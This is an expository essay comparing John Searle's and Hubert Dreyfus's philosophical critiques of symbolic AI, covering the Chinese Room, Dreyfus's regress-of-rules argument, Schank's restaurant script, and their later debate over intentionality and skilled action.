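# John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus: two Berkeley critics of artificial intelligence compared

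## The two philosophers and the research program they attacked

John Searle (1932–2025) and Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) were American philosophers who taught in the same department at the University of California, Berkeley, for nearly fifty years. Both became known well beyond philosophy for rejecting, for different reasons, the idea that a mind is a kind of computer program. Dreyfus, a follower of the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, argued that nobody can write down human know-how as a set of rules, so programs made of rules would fail at much of what people do easily. Searle, who had trained in the philosophy of language at Oxford, argued that a program could give all the right answers and still understand nothing. They also disagreed at length in print about what goes on in the mind of someone acting skilfully.

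### Symbolic AI

Searle and Dreyfus first criticized programs from symbolic AI, the dominant approach to artificial intelligence from the 1950s to the 1980s. Early computers calculated with numbers, and symbolic AI began when Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who worked with the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, saw that the patterns inside a computer could also stand for chess pieces or the premises of an argument. In *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, Dreyfus (1998) credited them with showing, through working programs, that a computer could represent things with symbols and operate on those symbols to solve puzzles and play games.

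A toy example gives the idea. Suppose a program holds the entry BIRD(TWEETY), which its programmer reads as "Tweety is a bird", and also this rule:

IF BIRD(x) THEN CAN-FLY(x)

The program searches its entries for one that begins with BIRD, replaces x with the term in brackets, and adds CAN-FLY(TWEETY) to its store. Another rule can then use the new entry to add another. With enough entries and rules, the program will answer questions whose answers nobody typed in.

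Each step in the example depends only on the shapes of the symbols, so the program would run exactly as before if the programmer replaced BIRD throughout with G0047. Searle attacked this dependence on shape alone. The rule is also wrong about penguins and birds with broken wings. The programmer can add exceptions, but then the program needs a way to tell when an exception is worth checking, and Dreyfus thought this need would create endless problems.

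Researchers in this tradition took such programs as a model of human thought in general. They held that a person's knowledge consists of many separate facts, each stored in the head as a string of symbols, and that thinking consists of applying rules to these strings, mostly without noticing. In 1976 Newell and Simon hypothesized that a physical system that manipulates symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. This implies that the brain must work this way too, since symbol manipulation is necessary for intelligence, and that a computer with the right symbols and rules would be intelligent whatever it was made of, since symbol manipulation is sufficient. As Searle pointed out in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), part of the appeal was that a scientist could hope to describe what is essential about the mind without relying on introspection or waiting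 for neurophysiology.

In the late 1950s Simon predicted that by 1967 a computer would be world chess champion and would have proved an important new theorem, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, but none of this had happened by then.

### Dreyfus

Dreyfus came from Terre Haute, Indiana, and entered Harvard in 1947. There he acquired a passion for Heidegger that sustained him throughout his career, as his colleague Hans Sluga wrote in the University of California Academic Senate's *In Memoriam Hubert Dreyfus*. He studied in Freiburg, Louvain and Paris before teaching philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1960.

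Brey (2001) recounts that Dreyfus was teaching courses on philosophical theories of knowledge and perception when students began telling him that the computer had made those theories obsolete. They pointed to the work in Marvin Minsky's laboratory at the same university. The researchers there seemed to Dreyfus to be basing an engineering project on the old rationalist picture of the mind, which the philosophers he admired had spent decades criticising.

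RAND then hired Dreyfus as a consultant to review Newell and Simon's work. He wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report of about a hundred pages. Paul Armer, who had commissioned it, had expected an impartial assessment and delayed its publication. Simon called it garbage and resented seeing RAND's name on it. At MIT, the mathematician and AI researcher Papert (1968) replied with a long memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*. Dreyfus later recalled that his colleagues in AI did not dare to be seen having lunch with him. Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written the early conversation program ELIZA, disagreed with Dreyfus but made a point of eating with him in public.

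In 1968 Dreyfus moved to Berkeley. He expanded the report into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which he revised in 1979 and again in 1992, when he retitled it *What Computers Still Can't Do*. Between the two revisions he wrote *Mind over Machine* (1986) with his younger brother Stuart, a Berkeley professor of industrial engineering and operations research. *Mind over Machine* attacked expert systems, a then-fashionable kind of program in which engineers tried to store a specialist's knowledge as rules.

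His other main work was on Heidegger, especially *Being-in-the-World* (1991), a commentary on Heidegger's *Being and Time*. According to Sluga's account for the University of California Academic Senate, the main idea Dreyfus took from Heidegger was that people's concepts of things rest on their practical dealings with them, so knowing how comes before knowing that. Someone who holds this view will expect an AI project that begins with stored facts to have started in the wrong place, which connects Dreyfus's work on Heidegger to his criticism of AI. He formally retired in 1994 but, according to Times Higher Education's *Hubert Dreyfus, 1929-2017*, kept teaching until the end of 2016. He died on 22 April 2017.

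### Searle

Searle came from Denver and studied at the University of Wisconsin before going to Oxford on a Rhodes scholarship. His teachers there included J. L. Austin, who had drawn attention to how much people do by speaking. For example, someone who says "I promise to come" is making a promise rather than reporting one. Searle joined the Berkeley faculty in 1959, and his first book, *Speech Acts* (1969), developed Austin's observation into a systematic theory of promising, ordering, stating and other such acts.

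Searle came to AI more than a decade after Dreyfus, and for a different reason. By the late 1970s some researchers were saying that their programs could understand English. Roger Schank's group at Yale had written programs that used stored background information to answer questions about short stories. "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) was Searle's reply to the claim that such programs literally understand what they read. It introduced the Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he does not understand. The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the article with 27 commentaries and Searle's answers to them.

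In a later lecture, *The Phenomenological Illusion*, Searle (2005) says that his next book, *Intentionality* (1983), was the hardest philosophy he had attempted. He recalls that he first read what analytic philosophers had written on the subject and found it feeble. He then tried Edmund Husserl's *Logical Investigations*, was disappointed, gave up on earlier writers and worked alone for several years. When the book came out, readers told him it was Husserlian. He was astonished, and insisted that he had learned a lot from Gottlob Frege and Ludwig Wittgenstein but literally nothing from Husserl.

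Searle's later books dealt with social institutions, rationality and perception. Daily Nous' *John Searle (1932-2025)* dates his time on the Berkeley faculty from 1959 to 2019, when the university stripped him of his emeritus status after finding that he had violated its sexual harassment policies. He died on 17 September 2025, according to Kuhn (2025) in *John Searle (1932-2025)*.

### Intentionality, phenomenology and logical analysis

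Searle and Dreyfus spent most of their time arguing about intentionality, which is also the title of Searle's 1983 book. A mental state has intentionality if it is about, or directed at, something. The belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a craving for chocolate is directed at chocolate. The word is a little misleading, because intending to do something is only one case. Beliefs, fears, hopes and memories have intentionality too. Some mental states lack it, such as Searle's example of anxiety that is not about anything. The object doesn't have to exist, since people have thoughts about Harry Potter. In the toy program above, the question is whether BIRD(TWEETY) is about a bird for the program itself, or only for the person who wrote it.

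Dreyfus approached the subject through phenomenology, the study of lived experience. Husserl, who founded the tradition, proposed to set aside questions about how the world really is and describe the structure of conscious experience. A phenomenologist looking at a red surface, for example, tries to grasp what is essential to redness, beyond how this particular shade looks. Heidegger and the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty turned the tradition toward practical activity. A carpenter driving in a nail normally attends to the work and hardly notices the hammer. She does not first observe an object with a certain weight and shape and then decide how to use it. Dreyfus thought that such descriptions were evidence about the mind, and that they counted against symbolic AI because a person in the middle of a skilled activity does not find herself consulting facts and rules.

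Searle's own method, which he called logical analysis, does not begin from experience. It consists in stating conditions: what has to be the case for a belief to be true, an intention carried out or a promise made. His model was Bertrand Russell's treatment, published in 1905, of sentences such as "The king of France is bald". France has no king, so it is puzzling what the sentence could be about, and whether it is true or false. Russell's answer was that it makes three claims at once. There is at least one king of France; there is at most one; and whoever is king of France is bald. In logical notation, with K for "is king of France" and B for "is bald":

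∃x (Kx ∧ ∀y (Ky → y = x) ∧ Bx)

The first claim fails, so the sentence is false, and the puzzle about whom it describes disappears.

Searle was interested in how Russell reached his analysis. Russell asked under what conditions the sentence would be true, rather than what it feels like to say it. A speaker may examine her experience carefully and never find the clause "there is at most one", but she can discover that the sentence contains this condition by asking herself what she would say if France turned out to have two kings. Logical analysis relies on questions of the form "what would we say if…?", which can reveal conditions that nobody has in mind while speaking.

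Searle extended the method well beyond true and false sentences. He asked what must hold for someone to succeed in making a promise, and part of the answer is that the speaker takes on an obligation, whatever she later wants to do. He also asked what must hold for a belief to be true, a desire to be satisfied or an intention to be carried out. He called these the mental state's conditions of satisfaction, and he thought that many of them never appear in consciousness.

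The two methods can be used together, as Searle himself said. He had no objection to phenomenology if it just meant examining the structure of consciousness, which he thought was a good beginning but not enough on its own. But the two methods can give different answers about the same case, such as whether a tennis player's stroke has conditions of satisfaction if she has no experience of aiming at anything in particular. Searle and Dreyfus argued about such questions in print from 1991 to 2005.

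### Colleagues and critics

Searle and Dreyfus were close colleagues. They taught seminars together on intentionality and related subjects, and Searle admitted that he had picked up most of what he thought about Husserl, Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty from Dreyfus. For years Dreyfus was convinced that Searle was repeating Husserl's ideas without having read much of him, and he cast himself as Heidegger in the dispute. He eventually conceded that Searle's views were not Husserl's, but he continued to criticise them.

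They also shared students. Sean Kelly, who later wrote a book with Dreyfus, had both men as advisers in graduate school. Kelly (2005) writes in *Closing the Gap* that he had become dissatisfied with mathematics and computer science, and that Searle's and Dreyfus's critiques of AI were a large part of why he became a philosopher. He thought the two exaggerated their differences. Both insisted, against most analytic philosophers of mind at the time, that any account of the mind must include the first-person point of view, and this ought to have made them allies.

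Searle and Dreyfus were more or less allies on AI. In the acknowledgments to his 1980 paper, Searle singles out six people for helping him overcome his ignorance of the field. They include Dreyfus and also Schank, whose work the paper criticizes. When Searle (1990) restated his case in *Scientific American*, he thanked Hubert's brother, Stuart Dreyfus, for comments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* lists Hubert Dreyfus's early work among four antecedents of Searle's argument.

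Dreyfus and Searle meant different things by "computers can't think," so Searle's argument does not complete Dreyfus's. Dreyfus's case against symbolic AI was largely that computers would not manage to do some of the things people do, which anyone could refute by building the right program out of rules. Searle argued that a computer might do all those things and still have no thoughts. In his thought experiment, the program's answers are as good as a native speaker's, and he was happy to say that his desk adding machine had calculating capacities but no intentionality. Other critics of AI can also be sorted by whether they deny that machines can perform or deny that performance amounts to understanding. A sufficiently impressive machine would settle the first dispute, but it is much less clear how, if at all, it would affect the second.

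## Why a program does not understand, and why rules do not capture know-how

### Schank's restaurant program

Searle and Dreyfus both criticised a program that answered questions about stories set in restaurants, so it is a good case for comparing them. Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote it to imitate the way people fill in what a story leaves out. Searle gives two examples. In one, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. In the other, he likes the hamburger and leaves the waitress a large tip. Neither story mentions whether he ate the hamburger, but any reader can tell, and Schank's program could answer such questions too.

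The program relied on a script, a stored list of what normally happens in a familiar situation. *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992) reproduces the restaurant script, which has roles for a customer, a waitress, a chef and a cashier, and four scenes: entering, ordering, eating and exiting. Each scene is a series of basic actions with code names, such as PTRANS for moving from place to place, MTRANS for telling somebody something and INGEST for eating. If a story mentions only that a man ordered a meal and later paid for it, the program can supply INGEST from the script, where eating comes between the two.

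### Searle's argument

Searle was attacking what he called strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer thereby has a mind. He had no quarrel with weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying minds. He later restated his argument as a short list of premises, which SIUE's *Searle*, a set of university course notes, gives roughly as follows:

1. Programs are purely formal.
2. Minds have contents.
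3. Form alone is not enough for content.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

"Formal" means depending only on the shape of symbols, which is why the programmer could rename BIRD as G0047. Contents are what mental states are about, and they have no particular shape, since people can express the same belief in many languages. The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and most of the controversy is about the third premise.

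One reason to accept the third premise is that a formal system can be interpreted in many ways. Symbols that Schank reads as a story about a hamburger could also be read as a record of stock trades, and their shapes don't determine which reading is right. Searle's better-known reason is the Chinese Room.

Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching symbols across the batches by their shapes and for choosing which symbols to hand back in response to the third. Without his knowing it, they call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the symbols he hands back answers, and the rules the program. In time he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions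 about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories and has no idea what the Chinese ones are about.

If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese. In his example, Searle runs the program and still doesn't understand Chinese. The program gives a computer nothing that it doesn't give him, so the computer doesn't understand Chinese by running it either. Searle stipulates that the answers are perfect, so his argument also applies to programs better than Schank's.

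Searle denied only that anything could think solely because it runs a program. He thought that machines could certainly think, since brains are machines that do, and he allowed that an artificial brain or a Martian made of different stuff might think too. But he saw no reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything, just as a simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

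### The systems reply and the robot reply

The most common objection is the systems reply. Its defenders agree that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they say that the whole system does, and that he is only one part of it, along with the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a parallel from Paul and Patricia Churchland, who agreed with Searle that the room understands nothing. No neuron in a person's brain understands English, they wrote, although the whole brain does.

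Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which Chinese word means hamburger. If he doesn't understand, Searle argued, the system can't either, because it is just a part of him.

That last step is weak because it assumes that a person must understand whatever any part of him understands, which many critics deny. The philosopher David Cole, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, suggests asking the man, in Chinese, what he had for breakfast or what he thinks of Mao. The replies will not express Searle's memories or opinions. Any understanding here would belong to someone else, whose beliefs come from the program, and Searle's ignorance of Chinese is no evidence that this second person doesn't exist.

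Searle had considered a version of this idea in 1980. He objected that the only reason to believe in a second mind was that the answers were good, and the question at issue was whether good answers are enough. His objection seems right. The memorising story doesn't rule out another mind, but the systems reply gives a reason to believe in one only to people who already think that the right processing is sufficient for a mind.

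Searle also thought that the reply would make minds far too common, because at some level of description a stomach processes information too, and an observer can treat food as its input. He later developed this into a separate argument that a physical process counts as computation only because someone interprets its states as symbols, whereas digestion and thought go on whether or not anyone interprets them. If so, nothing is by nature a digital computer, and nobody could discover that the brain is.

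According to the robot reply, people know what hamburgers are because they have seen and eaten them, so perhaps the computer needs a body. On this view, if the computer were put in a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, its symbols would be about the things it saw and handled.

Searle first pointed out that the robot reply gives up the original claim, since it adds causal relations with the outside world to the manipulation of symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and treats them all as symbols.

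Jerry Fodor, one of the main architects of the computational theory of mind, accepted the first point but not the second. He thought symbols could acquire meaning through the right causal connections with the world. A man passing notes inside the robot's head is obviously the wrong connection, but it doesn't follow that no connection would work. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right ones were. Searle was not persuaded and continued to tie meaning to consciousness.

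Fodor's objection is good against Searle's second thought experiment, but it doesn't save strong AI. If meaning depends on causal connections, the same program could be about hamburgers in one machine and about nothing in another, so the program alone is not enough for meaning. Margaret Boden tried to defend more of strong AI by attacking the first premise, that a program is purely formal. She argued that running a program makes a machine do things, and that this gives the program a "toehold in semantics". Searle had granted programs only one causal power, producing the next stage of the same formal process.

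### Dreyfus's four assumptions

Searle assumed, for the sake of argument, that the programmers had succeeded completely, and asked what they would have achieved. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus asked why they had achieved so little and why they were still optimistic. He traced their optimism to four assumptions, which he thought they had mistaken for obvious truths.

The biological assumption is that the brain works like a digital computer, with neurons as its on/off switches. Dreyfus considered this an empirical claim and thought the evidence had come to count against it. Although a neuron fires all or nothing, the brain would be digital only if each pulse corresponded to a step in the processing. If the rate of the pulses matters instead, as the computer pioneer John von Neumann suspected, then the brain is more like a slide rule, which works with continuous quantities.

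The psychological assumption is that the mind applies formal rules to bits of information, whatever the brain may be doing. Dreyfus thought much of its appeal came from an ambiguity in the phrase "process information". In the ordinary sense, people process information whenever they make sense of what they see or hear. In the technical sense, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 for telephone engineering, information has nothing to do with meaning, and a string of nonsense can contain as much of it as a meaningful message. The fact that people process information in the ordinary sense doesn't show that they do so in the technical sense.

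The epistemological assumption is more modest. It allows that people may not follow rules even unconsciously, but it says that rules can describe whatever they do in an orderly way and that a computer could use those rules to do the same. Dreyfus gives the example of a cyclist, who keeps his balance by riding along a series of curves. The faster he goes, the gentler the curves: their curvature κ depends on his speed v according to

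κ ∝ 1/v²

This describes what a successful cyclist accomplishes, but not what is going on in his brain or mind as he rides. Dreyfus thought the same of linguists' grammars. They specify which sentences are well formed, but not how a speaker knows what to say, or what somebody else means, on a particular occasion.

The ontological assumption is that everything relevant to intelligent behaviour consists of facts that are independent of each other and of any situation. Dreyfus thought it was the deepest of the four assumptions because a digital computer has to receive its data in this form.

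### The regress

The epistemological assumption leads to a regress. A rule for using a fact applies only in some contexts, so the program needs another rule for telling which context it is in. That rule also applies only in some contexts, and so on. Dreyfus took this argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A programmer can stop the regress if there are facts that the machine can read in and that mean the same in every context. The ontological assumption is that such facts exist.

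To show that there are no such facts, Dreyfus borrowed an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a critic of machine translation. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Readers immediately realise that this is a playpen, because they know how big toy boxes and fountain pens are. Marvin Minsky proposed giving the program some common-sense geometry. Dreyfus replied that if someone whispered the same sentence in a James Bond film, the pen might well be a fountain pen. The usual sizes of boxes and pens would be the same, but they would no longer determine what the sentence means.

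The relevance problem is the difficulty of giving a program rules that tell it which of its many facts matter in the present situation. To apply such rules, the program has to recognise what kind of situation it is dealing with. It could look for telltale features, but any number of things might be telling, including how many people are present, the temperature and the day of the week. A wider context would narrow these down. In ordinary social life, for example, people's clothes usually matter and the number of insects in the room doesn't. But then the program has to recognise that this is ordinary social life. Joseph Weizenbaum proposed starting with the widest context, a shared culture, and working down from there. Dreyfus replied that the widest context is human life itself, which nobody identifies by checking its features.

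Dreyfus argues that people escape the regress because they are always already in a situation. Their expectations from a moment ago affect what they notice next. Their needs make some things stand out, and their bodies are ready to deal with things in certain ways. A person who takes an apple for wax sees the haze on its skin as dust, while a person who takes it for fresh fruit sees the haze as moisture. Neither starts with a neutral haze and then interprets it. Searle, too, came to think that representing anything depends on capacities that are not themselves representations. He called these capacities the Background.

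Schank's script has the same problem on a small scale, as Dreyfus argued in the introduction he added to his book in 1979. Schank could extend the script to cover a dish that has run out or a mistake in the bill. But there might also be too many flies on the counter, or, as in the film *Annie Hall*, the customer's girlfriend might order pastrami on white bread with mayonnaise. Schank's solution was to have the program wait for the story to mention anything out of the ordinary, as stories usually do. Dreyfus pointed out that the story's author has then done the difficult part, judging what was unusual enough to mention. Choosing the right script is hard too. Some people go into restaurants to make a phone call, hide from the police or leave a bomb, and readers don't expect them to sit down and eat.

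Dreyfus suggested asking Schank's program whether the waitress was wearing clothes, whether she walked forward or backward, and whether the customer ate with his mouth or his ear. If the program couldn't answer, he thought, its earlier correct answers had been tricks or lucky guesses. Searle and Dreyfus agreed that the program understood nothing. Dreyfus's evidence was that it would fail on easy questions like these, but Searle's argument did not depend on whether it could answer them.

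### A proof, or only a poor record?

Dreyfus sometimes wrote as though he had shown that rule-based AI was impossible. In 1972 he said that the human form of life "cannot be programmed" and that the computer model of reason must fail. But in the same book he said that only experimentation could determine what faster machines and cleverer programs would achieve.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in November 1973. He took Dreyfus to be arguing that artificial intelligence is impossible, and thought Dreyfus hadn't shown this. Williams agreed that the regress of rules ends in facts about how people simply go on. But he saw no reason why people couldn't explain these facts, and if they can, perhaps they can also build them, or a weaker version of them, into a machine. He also thought Dreyfus was asking for too much, since even a program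 with a fragment of human intelligence, or with the intelligence of a simpler animal, would be a triumph.

In a letter that The New York Review of Books printed in June 1974, Dreyfus answered that he had explicitly denied offering a proof. He had observed that programs did well when only a few clearly specifiable things could be relevant, as in checkers, where the colour and position of a piece matter but never its temperature. They did badly when anything might be relevant, as in translation. More recently, a program at MIT had conversed about a display of toy blocks, while another researcher there had failed to write one that understood a single episode of a children's story. As for fragments, Dreyfus said that a program with no concept of giving or wanting wouldn't have even a part of human intelligence. Williams apologised for overlooking the denial, but added that he still couldn't tell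 how much Dreyfus was trying to show.

Papert had made a similar complaint in 1968 about Dreyfus's earlier papers. He separated three claims: that there is some limit to what computers can do, that AI research had stagnated, and that the limit lay just beyond what existing programs could do. The first doesn't help a researcher who isn't told where the limit is, and Dreyfus supported the third mainly by pointing to the supposed stagnation. Papert also accused him of treating the failure of one method as proof that no method would work. For instance, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry. Dreyfus also didn't ask what a machine with a million times the capacity might do.

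Williams and Papert were right that the regress does not prove impossibility. At most it shows that no set of rules can settle every case without relying on something other than rules. A useful program only has to get enough cases right, and people make mistakes too. Dreyfus could still explain why rule-based programs had succeeded in some areas and failed in others, and predict that this would continue. By 1992 he held roughly this view, writing that nobody had proved this sort of AI impossible, but that it had reached a dead end and he saw no reason to think it could ever succeed.

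Dreyfus thought that engineers could in principle build an artificial person from parts sufficiently like those of a human body. Williams replied that anyone able to build one would understand how its structure produced its behaviour, and could then presumably model that structure on a digital computer. Dreyfus had accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of a nervous system, though he suspected that the calculation might be too large for any physically possible machine. He said that such a simulation would not be a success for AI researchers anyway, because they hoped to find rules for handling facts about the world and had no interest in solving equations about neurons. Searle thought that even this simulation would understand nothing, and illustrated the point with a man who turns valves in a system of water pipes, arranged like the neurons of a Chinese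 speaker, until the correct answer comes out.

### Two variants of Schank's program

Even if someone improved Schank's program until it could answer any question about any restaurant story as well as a person can, including the questions about the waitress, Searle would still deny that it understood the stories. He already assumed perfect answers in the Chinese Room. His argument has no bearing on whether anyone could write such a program or how useful it would be.

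For Dreyfus, it matters how the program works. If it consists of facts and rules, it is a counterexample to his claim that facts and rules cannot capture everyday understanding. If it works in some other way, as neural networks do, the regress of rules gives him no reason to expect it to fail. Either way, his argument does not settle whether the program understands the stories. He thought that a program must be able to answer the easy questions to count as understanding anything, but he didn't say that answering them would be enough.

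Programmers could instead abandon scripts and build a robot that learns about restaurants by going to them. Schank hoped for a program that would learn as a child does, and thought it might have to wait for a working artificial hand and eye. Dreyfus called this an evasion. He said that children learn mainly by picking up bodily skills for dealing with the world, rather than by collecting facts, and that the details make sense to them against that background. A robot that turned each visit into more facts and rules would still have the relevance problem.

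Dreyfus was less sure about a robot that learned in some other way. In 1972 he discussed a machine that starts with a few built-in reflexes, like a baby's responses to nipples and smiles, and learns from there. He granted that this might be a way out, but couldn't see how fixed responses would develop into flexible ones. Since children do develop flexible responses, his failure to see how is a gap in his account rather than an argument against the robot. He also didn't think it enough to put a digital computer on wheels and give it mechanical arms, but he gave no test for when an artificial body would be similar enough to a human one.

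Searle's answer would depend on what controls the robot. If a program does, he can take the computer's place and follow the program's instructions, including those for revising the rules as the robot learns, without finding out what a restaurant is. He admitted that people would be unable to resist believing that a robot that behaved just like a person had a mind, but he thought they would stop believing it once they learned how the robot worked. If the robot instead has the same causal powers as a brain, it does understand, whatever it is made of. Searle never specified these powers, and he said it was an empirical question which materials could have them, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. His argument therefore shows that running a program isn't enough to make the robot understand restaurants, but it doesn't settle whether the robot understands them.

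## Does skilled action have mental content?

Searle and Dreyfus agreed that a skilled tennis player is not running a program, but they disagreed about what is going on in her mind. Searle thought that when she returns a serve, she has an intention that represents what she is trying to do and causes her arm to move. Dreyfus thought that a good player absorbed in the game usually doesn't represent a goal.

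### Searle's theory of action

In *Intentionality* (1983), Searle argued that beliefs and intentions both have conditions of satisfaction but have opposite directions of fit. If a man believes that a door is shut when it is open, he should change his belief. If he intends to shut the door and it stays open, nothing is wrong with his intention, and he has to do something about the door.

Searle thought that perception and action both depend on what causes them. In *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*, Gehrman and Schwenkler explain that he treated the two as mirror images. A person sees a truck only if the truck causes her visual experience, and she acts intentionally only if her intention causes her body to move.

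People don't plan everything they do. Someone may get up and pace about the room without having decided to. Searle therefore distinguished a prior intention, which a person forms before acting, from an intention in action, which she has while acting. Mabaquiao (2009), in *A Review of Dreyfus on Heidegger's Critique of Husserl's Intentionality*, describes how the two are connected:

(prior intention →) intention in action → bodily movement

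The arrows stand for causes, and the brackets mean that an action can be intentional without a prior intention. It always needs an intention in action. If a woman raises her arm, her intention in action has roughly these conditions of satisfaction:

My arm goes up, and this intention causes it to go up.

The second clause is there because the arm might go up for some other reason. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield made patients' limbs move by stimulating the motor cortex. If a patient was trying to raise his arm when Penfield did this, the arm might go up as he wanted, but he would not have raised it. Conversely, a patient with his eyes shut may think he has raised his arm when a doctor has numbed it and is holding it down. Searle concluded that the intention and the movement are separate, and that either can occur without the other.

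In 1983 Searle claimed that when a person acts, she has a characteristic experience that seems to her to cause the movement. He also claimed that a conscious person always knows what she is doing without having to observe herself.

### The Background

Searle thought that an intention depends on other mental states and on abilities. His example is Jimmy Carter's desire to run for president, which Carter could not have had without believing that the United States is a republic, that it holds elections, that two main parties choose candidates, and so on. Searle called these other mental states the Network. He thought that the Network in turn depends on abilities that are not further beliefs, because beliefs and desires don't determine how a person interprets or applies them. A person who wants something from the refrigerator, for example, has to be able to walk over and open the door. Searle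 called such abilities the Background. Some of them, such as walking upright, are common to all cultures, and others vary with local practices, such as keeping food in refrigerators.

Dreyfus had reached a similar conclusion from the regress of rules, and the Background drew him to Searle's work. But Searle insisted that the Background consists of mental phenomena, even though they represent nothing. Dreyfus thought that its abilities belong to the body, and that Searle was still placing them in the head.

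### Dreyfus's objection

Dreyfus's case rested partly on how people learn. In *Mind over Machine* he and his brother had described five stages on the way to expertise:

1. A novice follows rules that ignore the situation.
2. An advanced beginner has dealt with real situations and starts to notice things that were not in the rules.
3. A competent performer chooses a goal and plans how to reach it. A competent driver, for example, no longer just follows rules for operating the car safely.
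4. A proficient performer sees straight away what matters, because she has been in many similar situations, but she still has to decide what to do.
5. An expert usually sees what to do as well, and does it without deciding.

An expert boxer, on this account, attacks when the whole scene resembles others in which an attack succeeded, without working out from the positions of the two bodies that he should. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus were arguing against expert systems, which they thought could reach competence at best. But their stages of learning also suggest that having a goal in mind is typical of people who are still learning, and that philosophers who find a represented goal behind every action wrongly attribute to experts what is true of learners.

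The five stages describe how expertise feels to the expert. They don't show that she has stopped using rules and goals, because with practice she may have come to use them quickly and unconsciously. The Dreyfus brothers answered that they saw no reason to believe this, which is weaker than having a reason to reject it.

In a 1993 essay, Dreyfus used Searle's theory of action as a stand-in for Husserl's, because Husserl had never worked one out. He pointed out that people spend much of their lives doing things like driving to the office, brushing their teeth, rolling over in bed or drumming their fingers during a dull lecture. He said they do not experience their intentions as causing these movements. A tennis player absorbed in a rally feels the situation draw the stroke out of her. If her position or swing is slightly off, she feels a tension and moves to ease it, without picturing where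 she should end up. Gehrman and Schwenkler mention the basketball player Larry Bird, whom Dreyfus liked to cite. Bird said that he had often passed the ball and only realised it a moment later.

Dreyfus agreed that people sometimes act as Searle described, when they are learning a skill or when a task becomes difficult. They may well then have a sense of effort and of making their bodies move. But he objected to treating these cases as the model for all other action. He thought skilled coping has intentionality, because it is directed at the world and sensitive to it, but no mental content.

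### "The Limits of Phenomenology"

Searle replied in *Limits of phenomenology* (2000), written for a volume of essays in Dreyfus's honour. *The Dreyfus-Searle Debate* (Masís 2019) quotes the central passages, in which Searle complains that Dreyfus has taken him to be describing what agents experience. "I am talking about the logical structure of intentional phenomena," Searle writes, and he adds that this structure typically does not lie on the surface.

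Searle then turns to a passage where Dreyfus said that people can cope skilfully without beliefs, desires or intentions. Searle says Dreyfus must have intended to write that passage, believed it and wanted to say it, or he would not have written it. Dreyfus was also conscious the whole time, Searle says, as people always are when they cope skilfully, "except in a few really weird epileptic cases". He concludes that skilled coping is "intentional behavior right down to the ground". In a remark quoted by Mabaquiao, Searle says that a tennis player is above all trying to win, and is trying to do it by serving harder and hitting ground strokes closer to the base line.

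Searle also denies being a follower of Husserl. He says he never described intentionality as a relation between a "self-contained subject" and an object outside it, and that he objected to the metaphors of inner and outer. Mabaquiao compares the two theories and sides with Searle. For Husserl, an abstract meaning gives a mental state its direction, whatever else the person believes or can do, whereas Searle holds that the state depends on the Network and the Background and could not be the same state without them.

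Searle's complaint that he was not describing experience is less convincing. In 1983 he said that acting involves an experience that presents itself as causing the movement, and Larry Bird's remark is evidence against that. But he also wrote that an intention in action need not be part of any conscious experience. He could therefore drop the claim about experience and keep the rest of the theory, as he more or less did after 2000.

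Dreyfus replied in the same volume. Masís reports him as saying that even if Searle was not Husserl's follower, he was still doing phenomenology, and doing it badly. Dreyfus granted that Searle had given a fair account of "effortful, deliberate, thoughtful action", such as lecturing on philosophy or writing about it, but said the account left out what people do in the flow of sports or when finding their way about. He also repeated that the Background capacities belong to the body and not merely to the mind.

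Lecturing is an awkward example for him. Gehrman and Schwenkler argue that even intellectual work can be absorbed coping, since a practised lecturer varies her pace, makes eye contact and responds to the mood of the room. But she is presumably also trying to explain something, just as a tennis player may be trying to win while giving no thought to the angle of her wrist. Searle's examples are mostly about the larger aim and Dreyfus's about the small adjustments, so for much of the exchange each was right about the part of the action he was describing.

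### A tennis stroke

Searle names his diagnosis in *The Phenomenological Illusion* (2005). He uses the term for phenomenologists' tendency to treat as unreal whatever people do not experience, and to treat whatever they do experience as real enough. He compares walking to the door without thinking about it with walking there while concentrating on every step. The two feel different, but he sees no difference in logical structure, because in both cases he succeeds only if his intention in action causes his legs to move.

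Dreyfus had said that a tennis stroke has "conditions of improvement" rather than conditions of satisfaction. The player can feel her swing getting better without knowing in advance what a perfect swing would feel like. Searle accepts this description but thinks Dreyfus contradicts himself by concluding that the player represents nothing. Searle argues that a condition is always a condition that something is the case, here that the swing is better, and that improving is one way of succeeding. He uses "representation" for anything that has conditions of success, whether or not there are pictures or sentences in the head. He had made the same point in 2001 about his dog, which he thought had beliefs and desires but did not think in sentences. He therefore concludes that the tennis player does represent something.

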